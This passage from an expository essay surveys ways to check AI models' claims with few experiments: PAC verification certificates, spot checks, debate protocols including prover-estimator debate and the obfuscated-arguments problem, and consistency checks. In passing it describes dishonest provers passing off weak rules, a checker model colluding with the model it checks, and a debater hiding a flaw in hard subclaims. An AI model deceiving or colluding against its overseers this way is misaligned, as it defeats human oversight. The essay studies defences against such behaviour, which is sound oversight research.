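For a single cut-off, checking the certificate takes about as many assays as finding a good cut-off without help. Certificates save assays when the rule has many parts. Suppose the molecules belong to d chemical families, each with its own cut-off. Learning all the cut-offs takes a number of assays roughly proportional to d. If the company sends a certificate for each family, the laboratory can check them all together with a number roughly proportional to √d, by testing whether the errors in a random sample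 are distributed among the families as the company claims.

An auditor can run such a test without seeing most of the categories, by counting pairs of errors that fall in the same one. Suppose a company claims that its errors are spread evenly over 10,000 categories, when they are spread evenly over only 5,000. A random sample of 400 errors will contain on average about 8 such pairs if the claim is true, and about 16 if it is false. An auditor who rejects the claim at 12 pairs or more will be correct in about seven cases out of eight.

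Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that verification can't reduce the dependence on d any further. Their d is the *VC dimension*, a standard measure of a class's complexity. It is the size of the largest set of molecules for which every possible pattern of answers matches some rule in the class.

Suppose each assay on those d molecules might be a coin flip, so that no rule can beat guessing, or each molecule might have a fixed answer, so that some rule is always right. The verifier has to tell these cases apart, or a dishonest prover could pass off a useless rule as the best available. The results look identical in both cases until the same molecule comes up twice. With 10,000 molecules, it takes about 118 random draws to have an even chance of a repeat. In a later version, Mutreja and Shafer sharpened the limit to about √d/ε², compared with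 about d/ε² for learning without a prover.

In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) show that this problem is closely related to testing distributions. In their protocol, the prover sends its rule along with a full description of how cases and answers are distributed. The verifier draws random cases and tests whether the description is accurate enough to give every rule in the class roughly the right error rate. If it is, the verifier can use the description to calculate whether a better rule exists. Any efficient test of this kind therefore gives an efficient verification protocol. Bun and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that an auditor can turn certain verification protocols into tests.

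The saving depends heavily on the class of rules:

| Class of rules | Samples to verify | Samples to learn |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off in each of d families | About √d, for an error rate within about twice the best | About d |
| Binding predicted in any of k ranges on one scale | About √k/ε² | About k/ε² |
| Binding predicted in any of k separate boxes, using several features | About k^(6/7), times other factors | About k |
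| Classes that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed to be hard | About d | About d |

For boxes, the other factors include a power of log k, so the guaranteed saving appears only when k is extremely large. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) uses Mutreja and Shafer's limit to show that verifiers need a number of queries exponential in √d if they ask publicly for population averages instead of drawing individual cases.

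### Using a full list of answers

A laboratory with a fixed pool can do much better than √d if every molecule has one true answer. The company sends an answer for each of the 10,000 molecules, and the laboratory assays 100 at random. If all 100 answers are right, the laboratory can be 95% confident that at most 2.95% of the list is wrong. In that case, any rule's error rate on the list is within 2.95 percentage points of its true error rate. The laboratory can then choose the rule with the lowest error rate on the list, and its true error rate will be at most 5.9 points higher than that of the best rule in the class.

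This works however complex the class is. Mutreja and Shafer's limit doesn't apply, because their proof relies on the possibility that the results are pure noise. Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues (2024) prove a related result in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*. For any class of yes-or-no rules, the verifier needs only a constant number of labelled examples if the honest prover may have unlimited computing power. They consider the problem trivial in that case, so most of their work requires the honest prover to be efficient too.

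The drawback is that this method requires a list of answers that are already nearly all correct. If the list comes from the model that is right on 95% of molecules, the chosen rule could be up to 10 points worse than the best. There is little need to check how close the model itself is to the best, since a model with a 5% error rate can't be more than 5 points worse than a perfect one. PAC verification is more useful when even the best rule in the class makes many errors.

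A prover can also run experiments for the verifier. In another protocol from Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover can obtain the answer for any case it chooses, while the verifier can obtain answers only for random cases. The verifier sends the prover a list of cases that includes some whose answers the verifier already has, without revealing which. If the prover falsified a tenth of its answers, 29 of these hidden checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false answer.

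Gur and colleagues reduced the number of random examples that such protocols need. For rules that depend on only k of a molecule's n features, the number grows with 2^k and doesn't depend on n. With 5 relevant features out of 1,000, it would be some multiple of 32. Their guarantee assumes that every combination of features is equally common, which is unlikely for real molecules.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) applies spot checks to claims about how individual training examples influenced a model. The prover does most of the computation, and the verifier repeats a small random part of it. The verifier's work then grows roughly as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, a tenfold reduction at ε = 0.1 if constants and logarithmic factors are ignored.

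### Narrowing a dispute to one experiment

Suppose a model uses a 1,000-step argument to conclude that a compound is safe, and one experiment can check any single step. If only one step is wrong, testing 100 steps at random has a 90% chance of missing it. A second model, rewarded for finding mistakes, could point to the faulty step, and one experiment would confirm the mistake.

AI safety researchers call this kind of contest *debate*. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for them to judge directly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, analyse debates in which the judge can consult an *oracle*, a costly source of answers. They mainly have human judgement in mind, but the oracle can also be a measurement. One of their protocols works as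 follows:

1. Model A writes out every step of its argument.
2. Model B names one step that it claims is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. B wins if the step is wrong, and A wins if it is right.

If all of A's steps are right, B can't win, no matter how much computing power it has. If the conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and B can win by naming it. The number of experiments doesn't depend on the argument's length, and the honest model needs little more computation than it takes to work through the argument once.

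Another protocol uses binary search to find the faulty step. If there are 1,000 steps, A states what holds after step 500, and B chooses which half to dispute. Ten such rounds narrow the search to one step.

Debate needs many more experiments when the oracle's answers vary randomly. Small errors in the stated probabilities of many steps can add up to a large error in the conclusion, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume a limit, K, on how much they add up. If no answer's probability changes by more than 1 point, the conclusion's probability changes by at most K points. The number of experiments is then proportional to K² and doesn't depend on the number of steps. But the constants are so large that, with K = 1, the protocol as printed requires about 20 million repeats of the disputed experiment. The constants are there to make the proof work, so a practical version might need far fewer repeats,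 but the theorem doesn't show that 100 assays would be enough.

The method also requires an argument that splits into checkable steps. The 10,000 binding predictions are separate claims, and only an assay can settle each one. A second model can still help by listing predictions it thinks are wrong. Suppose it lists 500, and the laboratory assays 20 of these at random and finds that all 20 are wrong. With 95% confidence, at least 86% of the listed predictions are wrong, so the first model's error rate across all 10,000 is at least 4.3%.

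A short list wouldn't show that the error rate is low, because the second model might be less capable, might have learned the same mistakes from the same data, or might be cooperating with the first. Similarly, in the 1,000-step argument, B's failure to find a mistake is good evidence only if B is able to find one and tries to.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Even if B is able and honest, it can lose when A breaks an easy question into hard ones. Suppose A claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A then splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains an actual factor. Both models can work out that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which, so B has to guess.

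Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. It arose in experiments with human debaters that Beth Barnes reported in 2020. The 2023 protocol avoids it by making A write out the whole argument, but this can take a lot of work.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes B's task so that A doesn't need to write out everything. A still splits the claim into subclaims, but B assigns them probabilities instead of picking the false one. A then chooses a subclaim and states whether B's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that the oracle can settle. In each round, A gains if it was right about the direction of B's error and loses if it was wrong.

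Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can tell which. B gives each a 90% chance of being true. If A picks one at random and bets that 90% is too low, it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average it gains nothing. B only needs to give probabilities that A can't improve on, which it can do here without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that B can find such probabilities with computation comparable to A's, as long as each claim has only a few subclaims. The bound on B's computation grows at least eightfold with each additional subclaim.

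An honest A has a harder task, because B can assign low probabilities to many true subclaims. The protocol therefore works only for *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't change too much when the probabilities change slightly. In a stable argument, if every subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of changing, for some small number ρ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of them do, ρ is 4, since overturning the majority requires a quarter of the supporting studies to be wrong. If the argument is a chain of 1,000 steps presented all at once, ρ is 1,000, because one mistake anywhere breaks it. Splitting the chain into halves lowers ρ to 2 at each level, but the advantage that the theorem guarantees an honest A shrinks with every level, to 1/2,048 of a point after ten. The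 protocol is therefore better suited to conclusions supported by many overlapping pieces of evidence than to long chains.

If no stable argument exists, the protocol may reject a true claim, but B can still defeat a false one. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrected it by changing the definition of stability.

Experiments with language models have tested simpler forms of debate. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models argue over questions about a text that the judge couldn't read in full. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate and 60% without one, while model judges answered 76% and 48% correctly. Zachary Kenton and colleagues reported the same year that debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but had mixed results on other tasks. In these studies, the experimenters already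 had the right answers and the judges didn't pay for experiments, so the results don't show how many assays a debate could save.

### Checking predictions against each other

In the 2023 debate protocol, the judge can also question separate copies of a model, which can't coordinate their answers. If two copies give contradictory answers to the same question, at least one must be wrong. An auditor can look for such contradictions in any model's predictions without running any experiments.

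For example, chemists can write the same molecule as many different strings of text. Suppose the auditor enters all 10,000 molecules in two notations, and the model gives opposite answers for 300 of them. One answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least one of the two sets of answers contains at least 150 errors, an error rate of at least 1.5%. Physical laws provide other checks. If a model predicts that a complex falls apart at a rate of 0.001 per second and forms at a rate of one million per molar per second, its K_D should be 1 nanomolar. If the model predicts 10 nanomolar, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

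Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that some sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible for a record. In a test of bail decisions, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

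Paleka and other colleagues later applied the idea to language models that forecast future events, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They measured inconsistency by how much money a bettor could be sure of winning from the forecaster. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election, the bettor can sell it a 60-cent ticket on each candidate that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Forecasters with more consistent predictions tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

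Contradictions can also help an auditor decide which molecules to assay. Suppose the model's first list contains 500 errors, and 150 of them are among the 300 molecules with contradictory answers. If the auditor samples those 300 separately and divides the assays optimally between them and the rest, 100 assays are as informative as about 124 random ones. The gain is small because most of the errors in this example are among molecules with consistent answers.

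Consistent predictions don't prove that a model is accurate. A model that predicts no binding for every molecule would pass the notation test perfectly. Developers could also remove every contradiction by averaging the model's scores over several notations before converting them to yes or no, but this might leave most of the errors in place.
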